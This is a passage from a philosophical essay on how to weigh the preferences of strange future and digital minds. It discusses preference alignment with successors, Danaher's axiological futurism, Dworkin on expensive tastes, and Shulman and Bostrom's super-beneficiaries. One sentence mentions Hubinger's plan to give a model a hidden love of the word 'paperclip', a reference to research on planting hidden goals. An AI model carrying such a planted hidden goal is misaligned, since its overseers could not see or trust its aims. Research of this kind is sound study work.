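Anti-realism is more compatible with valuing strange minds than the essay suggests. It makes the verdict depend on what we would value after reflection, and many people would still care how others feel, whatever the feeling is about. Such people can welcome the tile lovers without believing in moral facts. But if the tile lovers called their universe perfect and we called it a waste, neither side would be mistaken, so there would be no way to settle the dispute.

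Distance from present human preferences therefore matters in itself on only a narrow range of views. An anti-realist may value resemblance to humans, a position the essay takes. A realist could believe that resemblance to humans is objectively good, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the moral truths happened to favour our own species. On other views, distance is at most a warning that something else, such as consciousness or friendship, may be missing.

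### Aims that rarely oppose ours

Strange successors could also affect beings other than themselves. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask how future agents' wishes for the world at large would compare with the ones we would hold after careful reflection. They describe a spectrum that runs from parallel, where future agents want exactly what we would want, through orthogonal, where each side is indifferent to what the other values, to anti-parallel, where future agents see value exactly where we see harm.

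Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider parallel and orthogonal preferences both likely. Future agents may be wiser than we are and have more time to reflect, which could bring them closer to the views we would reach ourselves. But they may not care about reflection, and whether reflection leads different people to the same conclusions depends partly on unsolved questions such as whether realism is true. Digital minds might drift from our preferences especially fast, because they would lack the brain structure all humans share.

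Anti-parallel preferences seem much less likely, because there are many more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. A paperclipper has no particular dislike of flourishing life, just as we have no particular dislike of paperclips. If preferences are pictured as arrows, two arrows pointing in random directions in a plane have about one chance in seven of being within 26 degrees of opposite. In a space with 1,000 dimensions this practically never happens, and nearly all pairs are close to a right angle. This gives only a rough idea of the odds, because real preferences aren't random. Some people are cruel or vengeful, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most human wishes for others are kind.

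Agents with orthogonal aims can still do terrible harm as a side effect. People built factory farms because they wanted meat, and the animals' suffering was incidental. The tile lovers might likewise create billions of digital workers to lay tiles and never ask whether the workers suffered. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for such workers would help a lot, since their creators could probably prevent most of the suffering while keeping most of the output. An agent whose only final preference is for the spiral has no such concern, and its workers would be much safer if it also cared mildly about a few other things.

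In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on aims parallel to ours as on aims anti-parallel to ours. Most resources could still go to orthogonal aims, which the ratio leaves out. They use it to ask whether humanity's survival would reduce suffering overall, from the standpoint of someone who cares only about preventing what is bad. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that agents with parallel aims would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving harm. If the ratio is R, and a unit of resources relieves as much harm as it can create, the expected relief for each unit of new harm is

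0.2 × 0.25 × R = 0.05R.

With R = 40, future agents relieve twice as much harm as they deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their figures wild guesses. They also call the result an upper bound, because there may not be enough existing suffering to use up the money.

One critic accepts the other steps but would grant a ratio of 10 to 1 at most. The break-even ratio is 20 to 1, so the relief would be at most half the new harm and the conclusion would reverse. The critic's main reason is that agents who spread widely will probably favour spreading life in general, and may think they are helping when they multiply populations that suffer. This resembles Buhler's worry that expansion selects against concern about suffering. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the actual ratio will be above or below 20 to 1.

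The critic also argues that suffering is simple to produce, while value may not be. Intense pain is enough to make a world bad. But people who think a good life needs many things at once will see little value in mindless pleasure, and may find that most futures contain plenty of simple suffering and hardly any complex value. Suppose such a person values each contented tile lover at 0.01 and each suffering worker at −1. One sufferer for every hundred tile lovers then cancels all the good. A hedonist who values each tile lover at 1 would accept the same universe with up to one sufferer per tile lover. The argument is therefore strong against people who believe value is complex, and much weaker against hedonists, who think pleasure is as simple as pain.

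These disputes rely on guesses about which values successors will hold. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* proposes a more systematic way to study those values. It describes a system of values as a list of goods, a set of beings who count, a ranking of the goods and beings, and an attitude towards them, such as maximising or protecting. A system can change when people add or remove goods, include or exclude beings, or alter the ranking. Researchers would first map the possible systems, then look for causes of change in history, across cultures and in experiments. They would work in interdisciplinary groups to reduce individual bias. Danaher wants to prepare for a range of scenarios without predicting which will happen. He thinks the work is worthwhile even if moral truths are eternal, because people's awareness of them still changes.

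Danaher sets aside some possibilities as too implausible to concern us much, such as a world that recognises only the pleasure of scratching one's knees as good. That seems reasonable for human societies over the coming decades. It is less safe for designed minds, since Hubinger planned to give a model a hidden love of the word "paperclip", which is almost as odd.

### Tastes that take a lot to satisfy

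The tile lovers always get what they want. Others may not, and if their satisfaction counts, they may seem to have a claim on everyone else's resources. Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem since Ronald Dworkin objected to the idea that justice requires people to be equally well off in their own eyes. Suppose two people share a weekly food budget of 100. One is happy with meals that cost 20, but the other needs plovers' eggs, which cost 80, to be equally happy. Making them equally happy would give the egg lover four times as much. Dworkin found this unfair and argued for equal resources, which would give each of them 50. Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that expensive tastes also play a role in John Rawls's account of justice and in Thomas Scanlon's argument for an objective criterion of well-being.

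Dworkin did want to compensate people for disabilities. The course notes *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that he imagined people buying insurance when they knew their ambitions and how much these would cost to pursue, but not whether they were disabled. They could insure against blindness because they might turn out to be blind, whereas someone who already knew they loved plovers' eggs would face no such risk. The notes add that Dworkin has to justify his choice of what people know, because it determines who gets compensation.

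Some egalitarians would deny compensation only for tastes that people deliberately cultivated. Few post-humans with exact tastes will have chosen them, so most could qualify for compensation on this view. A mind that wants one exact society because its designer made it that way is arguably as unlucky as someone born blind. On Dworkin's view, it would still get only an equal share.

Fine-grained preferences need not take many resources to satisfy, and Shulman and Bostrom mostly discuss minds that need few. Their "super-beneficiaries" are digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would yield 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian would then give these minds everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital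 Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two situations, one in which a single mind has a stronger claim than any human and one in which a great many ordinary minds outweigh humans by their numbers.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Humans might consider it over 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be much larger than today's.

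A later proposal reaches a similar split by valuing the welfare of groups. It adds up the square root of each group's total welfare, so further gains count for less when a group is already well off. If super-beneficiaries produce k times as much welfare from the same resources, the best share for humans is 1/(1 + k), which is about 0.1% when k is 1,000 and 0.01% when k is 10,000. But the result depends on how people define the groups. Dividing a population into n equal groups multiplies its contribution by the square root of n. If each exact taste made its holders a separate group, a population split equally among 100 tastes would count ten times as much as one with a single taste. Anyone who wanted more resources for digital minds would then have a reason to design them with as many different tastes as possible.

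Comparing the strength of different agents' preferences raises a similar problem. An agent's choices show how strongly it wants one thing relative to another, but they give no common unit for comparing agents. One remedy is to rescale each agent's utilities to have the same variance, say 1, across the possible outcomes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, and that an exact agent is satisfied with one of them and an easygoing agent with 50. After rescaling, the difference between satisfaction and disappointment is about 10 units for the exact agent and 2 for the easygoing one, so satisfying the exact agent counts five times as much. Shulman and Bostrom object to methods of this kind because they may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and because they ignore emotion and other signs of how much something matters to an agent.

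Whatever unit people choose, digital minds could multiply their claims by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world in which humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Such a society would probably limit reproduction, for instance by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. The same rule could apply to anyone who creates digital minds. The bond would then be small for minds that want a floor of ordinary tiles and very large for minds that want platinum ones.
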